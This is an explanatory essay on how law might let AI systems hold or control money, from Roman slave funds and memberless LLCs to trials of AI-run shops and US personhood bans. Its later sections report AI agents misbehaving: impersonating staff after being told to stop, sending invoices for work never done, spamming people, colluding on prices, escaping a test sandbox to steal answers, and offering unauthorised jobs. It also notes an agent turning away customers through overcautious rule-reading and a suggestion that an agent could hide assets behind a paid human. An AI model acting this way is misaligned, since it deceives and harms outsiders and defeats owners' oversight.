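In 1992 the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee. In his example, a human trustee lets a program place some of the trust's trades and after a while follows its advice on almost everything. The founder of a later trust does without a human trustee, to save the fee and avoid the risk of embezzlement. One objection was that an AI could not pay damages if it breached its duties, and Solum replied that it might carry insurance. He took more seriously the objection that a trustee needs judgment when something happens that the trust deed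 did not foresee.

As a trustee, Solum's AI would have legally owned property without benefiting from it, whereas a Roman slave with a peculium benefited from property he did not legally own. Several later writers preferred to start from the slave, because that model did not require creating a new legal person.

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed treating AI systems as agents in the legal sense. A program could then bind its user to any deal within the authority the user had given it. Suppose a shopping program is allowed to spend up to £500 on a laptop but offers £5,000 because of a bug. The user would have to pay if the law held people to whatever their software promised, but under agency law the user can argue that no reasonable seller would have believed the program had authority to pay ten times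 the usual price.

### A registered fund for a machine's debts

Andrew Katz, an English technology lawyer, had raised the problem of the overpaying program three years earlier, in SCL's *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008). He thought making the owner pay for everything works well for a program that does one job within tight limits, but less well once programs trade freely with each other. The members of a closed exchange can agree in advance who bears which losses, but such an exchange keeps most traders out, so Katz turned to the peculium.

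Under his scheme, an owner could register a program and set aside a fund for it, backed by a bank or an insurer. The register would show who owned the program, how large the fund was and how much of it earlier deals might use up. In return, the owner's liability on the program's contracts would be limited to the fund. The owner of an unregistered program would be liable without limit. The bank or insurer would probably require the whole sum as a deposit at first, and later accept a yearly premium in place of part of the deposit once it knew the risks.

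Suppose the fund is £100,000 and the program has made two contracts, on which it could owe at most £30,000 and £25,000:

uncommitted fund = 100,000 − 30,000 − 25,000 = £45,000

A supplier considering a £60,000 contract can see that the fund would leave him £15,000 short, and can ask the owner for a guarantee. When both sides are satisfied with a deal, they tell the register and the money becomes available again. Otherwise the claim lapses after a time limit.

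The Italian legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo developed the idea in *The Laws of Robots* (2013) as a "digital peculium". The fund was meant to let people use robots without risking ruin and to give those who dealt with the robots something to claim against. The machine would not own the fund or become a legal person.

Like the Roman claim on the peculium, Katz's scheme limits the owner's liability to the amount in a separate fund, even for deals the owner had forbidden. But the size of the fund would be public, and the owner would have no access to the money. Katz admitted he did not know what had stopped a Roman owner from emptying the fund before judgment. Under his scheme, creditors would not have to prove that an owner had done so.

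The harder thing to copy is the slave's own interest in the fund. A slave who hoped to buy his freedom had a reason to trade carefully, and Katz found it difficult to see how this could apply to software. The cap also gives the owner a reason to accept bad risks. Suppose a program with a £100,000 fund can take a gamble with an even chance of making £500,000 or losing £900,000. On average the gamble loses £200,000, but the owner keeps any gain and can lose only the fund:

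owner's average result = ½ × 500,000 − ½ × 100,000 = +£200,000

The fund suits trade much better than accidents, because lenders and suppliers can check the register and refuse to do business, while a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has no such choice. Katz limited his proposal to contracts, and even there he expected exceptions for fraud and for dangerous goods that kill or injure people.

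### More than one Roman remedy

Heine and Quintavalla think the peculium has received too much attention. The praetors allowed several kinds of claim against owners, each dividing the risk differently between owners and outsiders, and modern law could do the same. An owner who gave an AI a particular job would be fully liable for what it did within that job, as a Roman was for his shop manager. If it did something else, the manufacturer or programmer might bear the loss. An AI given more freedom to do business could trade with a capped fund, like the peculium. If a person and an AI worked so closely together that nobody could tell which of them broke a contract, the owner who benefited would pay.

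Heine and Quintavalla's comparison becomes strained when applied to flight-booking systems that learn to keep prices high together. They propose a pool of money that a court would divide among the victims, modelled on the Roman rule for dividing a slave's trading stock. But that rule divided one failed business among its creditors and did not make rival owners pay for what their slaves had done together, so it gives the proposal little support, even if the proposal is good.

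They also draw a lesson from a dispute over which liability rule came first. Most historians believe that the praetors introduced full liability for owners and capped liability later, while Luuk de Ligt suggests the reverse. On either view, the starting point depended on whom the praetors most wanted to protect. A government that wants owners to experiment with AI would begin with a cap, and one that worries more about the owners' customers would begin with full liability. Either government could add the other rule later.

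Heine and Quintavalla warn against treating Roman slave law as a blueprint for AI. Slaves were people who could think and feel, and they responded to incentives that would not work on a machine. They could also do a far wider range of work than AI could in 2023. This last difference has shrunk quickly since then, but it was the least important of the three.

### Agents that outlive their owners

A capped fund needs an owner to set it up and answer claims against it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then causes harm, there may be nobody to sue.

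"A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood", a paper from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties, as Kurki does, and would give an AI whichever of these solves a practical problem, without first settling what an AI really is. If the owner is known, the paper suggests a digital peculium in the form of insurance or money held in escrow. If no owner can be found, it would make the agent itself answerable, as maritime law does with ships. A claimant can have a ship arrested, and if its owner does not appear, a court can sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or stop its software.

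A ship is a good target for creditors because there is only one of it, whereas software can be copied and the copy can start again under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this problem to "phoenix" companies, whose owners close an indebted firm and reopen it as another. They would require agents to register before trading, and have the suppliers of the underlying AI models refuse service to any agent that had lost its registration. This could work for agents that depend on those suppliers, but an agent built on a model that anyone can download would not need a supplier.

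Chesterman objects to relying on slave law. He agrees that legal systems could create structures like the peculium for AI today, but says that long-discarded laws of slavery are "not the strongest case" for doing so. He worries more that people will use their machines to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for an accident, but the car might own nothing.

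For the near future, Chesterman would rather have traceable code, strict duties of supervision and compulsory financial security against harm. Financial security is close to Pagallo's fund in practice, so the two disagree mainly about who remains liable when the money runs out. Katz would let the owner stop paying at that point. Chesterman accepts that companies could be set up for AI systems if necessary, but wants any limit on liability to be open and subject to ordinary company law, under which courts can hold the people behind a company liable if they used it for fraud.

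### A company with no members

Company law may already allow AI systems more independence than any of these funds would. The limited liability company, or LLC, is a flexible American form of business. Its owners are called members, and a contract called the operating agreement sets out how it is run. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued that an LLC could give software most of the practical powers of a legal person.

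A founder would write an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a program decides, then give up membership. The company could still own property, make contracts and go to court, but no human would have a right within the company to overrule the program. Bayern (2021) sees an entity governed only or mainly by its operating agreement as new to the legal system.

The program could be quite simple. Bayern's examples include a vending-machine business that pays people to install and stock the machines, and a broker of online storage. The company would need a lawyer on call, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses it by default. It would also have to obey the law like any other company, and the state could dissolve it.

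Bayern's program would resemble the company director in Kurki's example whom nobody can dismiss. The company would hold title to the assets, the program would make the decisions, and the company would have no owner who could take the assets back.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, answers several objections, including one based on the work of his colleague Lauren Scholz. Scholz (2018) finds that accepted contract law offers only a "tenuous" case for enforcing contracts made by algorithms. The objection is that an operating agreement that leaves every decision to software might likewise be too vague to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder can make the agreement as specific as necessary.

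Bayern's main critic is the lawyer Matthew Scherer, who, by Bayern's account, relies on the wording of the statutes. New York defines an LLC as an organization of "one or more persons", so Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves. He also thinks courts would reject a company without people as absurd, even if a literal reading allowed it.

Bayern answers that a definition cannot override a statute's operative provisions, some of which expressly cover companies without members. Virginia lets people form a company with no members and sets no default time limit for finding any. Under a model statute that several states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 days without members, though Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change.

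Bayern seems to have the stronger argument about definitions. But legislators who allowed for a period without members probably expected it to end. Lawyers keep "shelf" companies ready for clients who will become members later, and a court could reasonably refuse to let a company remain without members permanently. Bayern cites no ruling on a company that software ran in this way.

He also argues that a challenge would reach the courts too late. Suppose such a company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out that software controls the company. Bayern asks what legal wrong they have suffered, and who would get the house if a judge declared the company dissolved. These are good reasons to let the purchase stand, but not to let the company continue indefinitely. A judge could respect its past deals and still order it to sell the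 house, pay its debts and close. It is less clear who should receive any money left over.

Scherer's argument would have to prevail in every state to block companies without members. Bayern (2019) explains in an Oxford law blog post that American states leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it is registered. If one state accepts companies without members, they can probably do business in the others.

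### Why LoPucki expected criminals first

LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) treated Bayern's idea as a threat. He doubted that the statutes allow companies without members, but thought other arrangements would leave software in sole control of a company. He called such a company an algorithmic entity.

He expected such companies to have their greatest advantage in crime, because the police cannot arrest a program and the threat of prison does not deter it. An honest vending business gains much less from having no director who could go to jail.

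A criminal program could collect a ransom in cryptocurrency without a company, but it would have trouble spending the money. It could not lease an office, open a bank account or sue a debtor. It might invent a human identity, but that is itself a crime, and someone would eventually ask to meet the person. A registered company avoids both problems, because it is lawful and its customers are used to dealing with different employees.

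LoPucki listed several reasons why someone might launch a company and give up control of it to software, including terrorism, philanthropy and curiosity. A founder might also want to avoid liability. If he instructed the software only to make as much money as possible and it later committed a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that he intended the crime.

Bayern saw few dangers in this, because software can already do the same things with the help of one willing person or company. LoPucki replied that a human collaborator usually has some scruples and can be threatened with prison. Software can also be copied into a new company within hours, while a criminal has to search for a second trustworthy partner.

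He did not expect governments to stop these companies, because registering companies is a business. Fees and taxes from it brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. A company can register in one place, operate in another and remain under the law of the first, so a state that bans software-run companies may simply lose them to a competitor. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 per cent chance of banning them. A program with a company in every one could expect to keep

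10 × 0.1 = 1 company

If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction would not ban them would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With fifty jurisdictions it would be over 99 per cent. Governments copy each other and sign treaties, so their decisions are not independent. Even so, a small state that depends on registration fees has a strong reason not to ban them.

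To test how closely officials looked, LoPucki registered a Delaware corporation that had no board of directors and was managed by another company. The state's filing office accepted the papers, though a judge might still object.

Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) responds instead that ordinary corporations already behave much as LoPucki fears AI-controlled ones will. This is partly true, but the managers of ordinary corporations can go to prison. A better reason to doubt his prediction is that most criminals want the money for themselves, and a founder who has given up control may never receive any of it. An anonymous company that he secretly controls would hide him nearly as well. LoPucki's argument is stronger for founders who want to cause damage and do not care about profit.

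He also complained that American states did not know who controlled the companies they registered. Congress addressed this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required many companies to tell the Treasury who controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so most of his complaint still applies.

### An AI-run company inside a human-controlled one

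In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), Karsten Brensing looks for a middle way between Bayern and LoPucki. He writes for the AGI Rights Project, which favours cooperation with AI systems over unilateral control of them. He proposes that an AI run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and make contracts. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company and act as its formal director, with the power to veto decisions or shut it down.

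The operating company's articles would limit what it could do, and independent auditors would check it every year. A serious breach, such as a violation of criminal law, would suspend the AI's authority automatically. Brensing was developing a pilot in Cyprus when he wrote.

The holding company is also supposed to bear ultimate liability, but company law does not normally impose this, because a parent company can usually lose no more than it has put into a subsidiary. Brensing points out that courts can look behind a company used to evade legal obligations, but a creditor would be much safer with a written guarantee.

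Half the net profit would stay in the operating company. The other half would pay for research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including the possible recognition of AI systems. If the company made a net profit of €200,000 a year, after ten years the AI would have €1 million in retained profit to work with, and another €1 million would have gone to these causes.

Katz, Pagallo, and Heine and Quintavalla mainly asked who should pay when a machine's deal goes wrong. Brensing is at least as interested in who holds power over AI systems, and whether others can see and challenge that power. He wants to restrain the AI, but he also wants humans to face legal and reputational consequences if they shut it down arbitrarily. LoPucki had worried about the power AI systems themselves could hold. Deciding who pays doesn't necessarily settle who holds power, since a well-insured company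 could compensate everyone it harmed and still build up influence that nobody could take away.

In Brensing's plan, the main protection against this is the person who controls the holding company. Roman owners often left a slave's fund alone because the business was profitable. Brensing's controller would not have that reason to leave the company alone, because he would receive no share of the profit. But he would take on legal risk for no return, and the people most willing to do that are probably supporters of AI rights, who may also be the least willing to shut the company down.

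## AI agents that handle money and run businesses

The software Bayern and LoPucki wrote about could barely run a vending machine and could not run a company. Since 2024, people have given AI systems real money to trade with, and most of the systems have lost it.

The largest sum belonged to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that could not spend any of it. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist in New Zealand, created the bot in 2024 and let it post jokes and manifestos on the social network X. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. The Information reports that someone then created a joke cryptocurrency in its honour, Goatseus Maximus, and that the bot promoted the coin without prompting from Ayrey. The price rose sharply within ten days. Admirers gave the bot coins, and at one point its wallet held about $37.5 million.

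Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it without a bank checking who they are, so an AI with its own key could control money directly. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, however, Truth Terminal could only produce text, and Ayrey announced in October 2024 that he managed the wallet himself and would move it to "a legal entity (trust or similar)". A news article also titled *Truth Terminal* says instead that Ayrey had no direct access, and that withdrawals needed approval from both him and a "Truth Terminal council". The arrangement may have changed between the two accounts, but in both, people decided what happened to the money.

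Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reported for the BBC that by October 2025 Ayrey was building a non-profit foundation around the bot, meant to protect its autonomy until governments give AI systems legal rights. Meanwhile, Ayrey asks the AI what it wants and tries to carry it out, much as the Franciscans' "spiritual friends" did for the friars. He also has to decide which of the bot's statements to take seriously, since it has claimed to be a forest, a god and Ayrey himself.

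The $37.5 million was a value on paper, because selling that much of a joke coin at once would push the price down. Ayrey later privately sold the bot's holding of another joke coin, Fartcoin. Jakobson reports in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future* that Ayrey made it a condition that the coins be "held responsibly".

The bot had economic power mostly because its readers bought what it praised. It didn't need authority to make contracts for this, and Ayrey could have locked the wallet without reducing that power.

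### A shop in an office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) gave an AI far less money but let it make many more decisions. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A Claude model nicknamed Claudius chose what to stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with the customers, who were Anthropic's staff. Andon Labs' employees filled the shelves and also posed to Claudius as the wholesaler.

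The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. According to Anthropic, an employee asked why the shop gave staff a 25 per cent discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Andon Labs reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of the agents running its other vending machines had made a meaningful profit either, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help.

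For a second phase, Anthropic used newer models and let Claudius see what each item had cost. It also made Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, and Anthropic thinks these procedures were among the most useful changes.

A second AI, which Anthropic installed as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both AIs ran on the same model, so the chief executive had many of the same weaknesses as the agent it was monitoring. Paying for this kind of monitoring may hardly reduce an owner's residual loss.

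Claudius still had a good deal of protection. It could not make payments, so a human checked every purchase, and a member of staff stopped it from agreeing to buy and sell onions at a future price, which American law forbids. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters talked a version of it into giving away its entire stock. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that within six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". His company now offers software for running businesses without people, so he has an interest in reporting success, but Anthropic's figures for the second phase also show a clear improvement.

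### A store and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs put its agents in charge of businesses with premises, employees and customers from the general public. Its founders signed a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco and gave an agent named Luna, which runs on Claude, a corporate credit card and $100,000. Five months later $60,000 was left. At that rate the rest will run out in well under a year, and those who signed the lease will still owe rent. Slashdot quotes an SFGate reporter who found the store empty on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the stock looked like joke Christmas presents. Customers there order by telephone, and when he asked for a soda called Olipop, Luna apparently misheard him and said it did not sell lollipops.

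Andon Labs gave another agent, Mona, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity and internet and got a permit for outdoor seating. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes for a menu that did not use them. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports sales of $5,700 and spending of more than $16,000 in roughly the first month. An Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's limited memory, which made it forget what it had already ordered.

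Some of the early spending went on setting up the café, but trade was still poor in November. The café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

These results look worse than those from Claudius's second phase, but the store and the café lacked the captive customers that Claudius had down the corridor, so the difference doesn't show that the models got worse.

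### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on 30 November 2026. Three leading models each thought up and ran five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business. All fifteen businesses lost money, $2,742 in total.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, though it sold nothing. It spent little on advertising and read a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned paying customers away. Google's Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256 per business. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 and made the other 11 sales, mostly of funeral programmes and of energy reports for builders.

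Fable was closer to breaking even than its loss suggests. It took in about $698 and lost $1,013, so its five businesses must have spent about $1,711. Only 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought anything, while a business run by people typically manages about 4 per cent. At that rate the same clicks would have brought in

698 × (4 ÷ 1.7) ≈ $1,642

and the loss would have shrunk to about $70, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill.

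But Andon Labs left out the cost of running the models, which can exceed all other costs. In a similar three-day trial by Bottleneck Labs, running the models cost about $400 per agent. If it cost as much for the December businesses, their average loss was over three times the published figure.

The models do much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, with suppliers who may try to cheat it and customers who demand refunds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in the December trial, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month, so on a straight line a model would match the human figure in

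(63,000 − 15,515) ÷ 822 ≈ 58 months

A linear trend probably underestimates the rate of progress, because GPT-6 Astra beat the next-best model by more than $4,300, which is over five months of progress at the usual rate.

Simulated customers come to the machine on their own, in numbers that depend on factors such as price, season and weather. A new internet business has to find its customers, and in December all 12 sales came through an advertisement. This difference probably explains much of why the same family of models can multiply its money thirty-fold in a simulation and sell nothing in three days of real business.

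### How an agent pays

An AI agent usually pays from an account that a person or company opened for it. The account holder passes the identity checks and receives a card number, often with a spending limit, and the agent enters the number on a seller's website as a human shopper would. The December businesses each had an American bank account and a debit card, while Claudius had no means of payment.

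In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent had a bank account with $250 and a virtual Visa card with $100. The company told it to grow a small iPhone app as much as possible. In 24 hours it spent $99.50, gained five users and earned nothing. Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447, and most of the remainder was presumably the cost of running the model.

A spending limit does not cap what an agent can promise or demand in its owner's name. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Together they spent only about $360 and earned nothing. But after email providers blocked one of them, Qwen 3.8, for sending too many messages, it sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had never done. The company cancelled the invoices. If anyone had paid, the company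 could hardly have defended itself by pointing to Qwen's $300 budget. A card limit restricts only what leaves the account, unlike Roman law, which capped what many owners owed on their slaves' contracts.

The five comparison questions have similar answers in all these cases. Some answers below are inferred from who opened the accounts or signed the lease.

| Case | Who has title? | Who decides day to day? | Who pays the debts? | Who can take the assets back? | Can the agent leave with them? |
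|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey, until a foundation takes over | People, after asking the bot | Ayrey or the foundation | Whoever holds the keys | No |
| Claudius | Anthropic and Andon Labs | The AI, but people approve purchases | The two companies | The two companies | No |
| Luna and Mona | Andon Labs | The AI, with help from staff | Andon Labs | Andon Labs | No |
| The December businesses | Andon Labs or companies it set up | The AI, with occasional human help | The same companies | Andon Labs | No |

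None of these cases shows an AI keeping money that its owner wanted back. Bottleneck Labs disabled its agents' email and other accounts after the trial, and reports no difficulty doing so. A company can also check an agent's bank balance whenever it likes, whereas the emperor Nero may have needed his paymaster's help to find the man's money.

That would change if an agent had an account its owner did not know about. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson assumes that AI agents cannot legally hold assets today, but suggests that one could pay a person to open an account and then use that person as a shield. The bank would see an ordinary customer. The citizen Archestratus did something similar when he gave a bond for the banker Pasion, although everyone knew whom he was helping. Pearson gives no example of an AI agent doing this.

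### The people they hired

Luna hired only two full-time workers for the San Francisco store. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune. Mona advertised on LinkedIn for a handful of barista jobs in Stockholm. Those baristas also work for Andon Labs, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

When an Anthropic employee reported shoplifting from Claudius's fridge, Claudius offered to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. It dropped the idea when a colleague pointed this out.

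Luna recommended dismissing a worker, and people reviewed the dismissal and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Headlines in August 2026 overstated Luna's role by saying it had fired the worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

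How much Luna decides overall is unclear. The website of the store, Andon Market, calls it an "AI-owned boutique" and includes one statement signed "Luna, Owner", but the founders hold the lease. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day about orders, prices and staff schedules, mostly without human input, and consults a human "Board" when stuck. Felix Carson, who works in the store, said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores an instruction from Luna when following it would leave the shop floor empty.

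Carson is the more reliable witness, because he has no store to advertise and sees what happens to the orders. Still, he called Luna a "decent manager", and nobody disputes that it deals with suppliers and keeps track of deliveries. White crewmen took orders from Simon Gray, the enslaved riverboat captain, because they knew the lumber firm backed their wages, and Luna's staff have the same reason to follow its instructions.

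### Whom the agents served

Claudius lost its owners money by being too generous to customers. Anthropic suspects this came from training it to be helpful. Unlike Cittus, the Athenian bank slave accused of taking money, Claudius kept nothing for itself, but its owners still lost money when customers bought cubes below cost.

Other agents harmed outsiders while pursuing the goal their owners had set. Grok 4.5, one of the seven models in the Bottleneck Labs trial, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that models in a simulated contest between vending machines agreed on prices, and that the one that had proposed a minimum price soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 misbehaved in the simulation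 and gave justifications for it. An owner might profit from such conduct for a while and later face legal action over it.

Mona used the name of an employee of its owner, Andon Labs, when it wrote to alcohol licensing officials, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. Andon Labs expressly told it to stop, but it did so again under a different employee's name.

Clear rules seem to help. Andon Labs banned cold outreach in the December trial, and nothing like Qwen's invoices has been found there. But Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable 5.2 refused to do that, and Astra would not even accept a website's terms of service on a business's behalf.

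Even rare misconduct adds up for an agent that works all day. If an agent cheated on 1 per cent of its tasks, the chance that it would cheat at least once in 100 independent tasks would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

By its own account Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, so it would reach 100 within a week.

The most serious case, which did not involve money, happened in July 2026. Pearson recounts that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their closed test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. They too were pursuing the goal they had been given, since the answers would get them a perfect score. Pearson thinks that if Hugging Face sued, OpenAI would be the obvious target, much as Titianus Primus was when his slave strayed into the barley trade.

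## Laws that bar or permit AI ownership

As of December 2026, AI systems are not legal persons, so courts attribute their deals to the people or companies that use them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages.

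However, the owner of an AI system does not always own what it produces. A Roman owner got everything his slave acquired, and Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, sought a similar rule when he applied for British patents on a food container and a flashing light. He said that his AI system had invented them and that, as its owner, he was entitled to the patents. The UK Supreme Court rejected his claim in December 2023. Under British patent law only a human being can be an inventor, and the court held that owning a machine does not give anyone title to its inventions.

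In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of paying for damage done by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament was mainly thinking about accidents, but a robot can pay damages only if it owns something, so the last option implied that robots would own property in some form.

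More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected to the new status in a 2018 open letter, partly because manufacturers might use it to avoid liability. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 Parliament itself recommended liability rules under which AI systems would have no legal personality. Later EU laws put the duties on humans and companies. For example, a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product, so its maker can owe damages for a defect.

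### What the American bans forbid

Some American states have banned AI personhood in advance. Idaho was the first, in 2022, though its legislators were more worried about rivers and animals. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) describes AI as almost an afterthought in the early bills. The Idaho law, reprinted in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, provides that AI, "nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". It does not affect the personhood of companies.

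North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah's 2024 statute forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects. In April 2026 Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" in its state code, according to FastDemocracy. The House passed the bill 93 to 2. According to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the sponsors had pointed to companies that appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives, but the law as passed does not mention who may run a company.

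Ohio's House Bill 469, which Republican Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, would go much further. Besides barring AI personhood and marriage, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any company and void any such appointment. It would also deny that they can be legal entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property". Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin contained similar lists of prohibitions.

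Suppose a man in Ohio has $50,000 and lets an AI make every decision about how to use it. He buys the flat the AI picks, charges the rent it sets, and signs whatever it drafts. The four laws in force do not apply to him, because he is a person, the flat is in his name, and nobody has granted the AI anything.

House Bill 469 would barely affect him either, even though it mentions "controlling" property. That clause covers only what Ohio would recognise in law, and the bill sets no penalty for taking an AI's advice. If he formed a company and made himself the director, he would not have appointed an AI to any position. The bill would require owners to keep "proper oversight and control measures" over AI systems that could foreseeably affect people's welfare or property, and failing to do so might count as negligence. So if the AI told him to skip a boiler repair and a tenant was hurt, he might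 owe damages. He would still own the flat and could go on obeying the AI. The English statute of 1391, by contrast, applied to the people who held land for monasteries.

| Law | Stage | What it denies an AI | A human who owns assets and follows an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Personhood | Not covered |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Personhood | Not covered |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Personhood, before any court or public body | Not covered |
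| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | The status of "person" in the state code | Not covered |
| Ohio HB 469 | Bill | Personhood, marriage, property and company office | Allowed, with a duty of oversight |

The Ohio bill would attribute everything an AI generates or manages to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". This resembles the Roman rule that Thaler wanted, but the developer, deployer and operator can be three different people. If a California laboratory develops a model, a Cleveland software firm builds a letting service on it, and the man with the flat uses the service, all three could claim to be the responsible person. A court would presumably give the rent to the man, but the bill does not specify which of them should get it.

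The bill is also gentler on parent companies than its sponsor's speeches might suggest. Claggett told News From The States that he wants courts to hold that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". But according to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, a claimant could recover from a parent company only by proving that the owners deliberately gave the subsidiary too little money to cover damages, that they used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability, or that the parent directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies to shield itself. A parent that gave its AI subsidiary a reasonable amount of money and left it alone would probably be safe, so it would have much the same incentive to stay out of the business as Roman owners had.

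The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* was still in a House committee in the spring of 2026. It lapses if it has not passed when the legislature's two-year session ends this month. A ban in Oklahoma passed the House 94 to 2 in March and then stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026), although its sponsor may bring it back.

### How much the bans change

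The enacted bans change little at present, because AI systems already had no rights. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. It also notes that the bans leave open whether a corporation can be run by something that is not a person.

Utah's law could matter for the memberless company that Bayern proposed. A company with a human owner is an ordinary company, however it makes its decisions. But if only a program is left in the company, an opponent could argue that a court that lets the company sue is in effect recognising AI as a legal person. Supporters could reply that the court is recognising a company, which Utah has always allowed. That reply seems to fit the statute's wording better, but a judge who found the arrangement absurd could cite the statute as a reason to reject it.

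The first challenge to Utah's ban, which covers animals as well as AI, was a lawsuit against the state by the Nonhuman Rights Project, a group that brings cases on behalf of animals. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional, and argues in part that the legislature made a decision that belongs to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

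In that article, Tony Rost objects that the state laws and bills close the question of AI personhood permanently, and suggests that Oklahoma's could have expired after ten years unless legislators renewed it. "Permanently" is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal any of these laws. But repeal requires a majority willing to vote publicly for AI personhood, whereas an expiry date would force legislators to reconsider the question.

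### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

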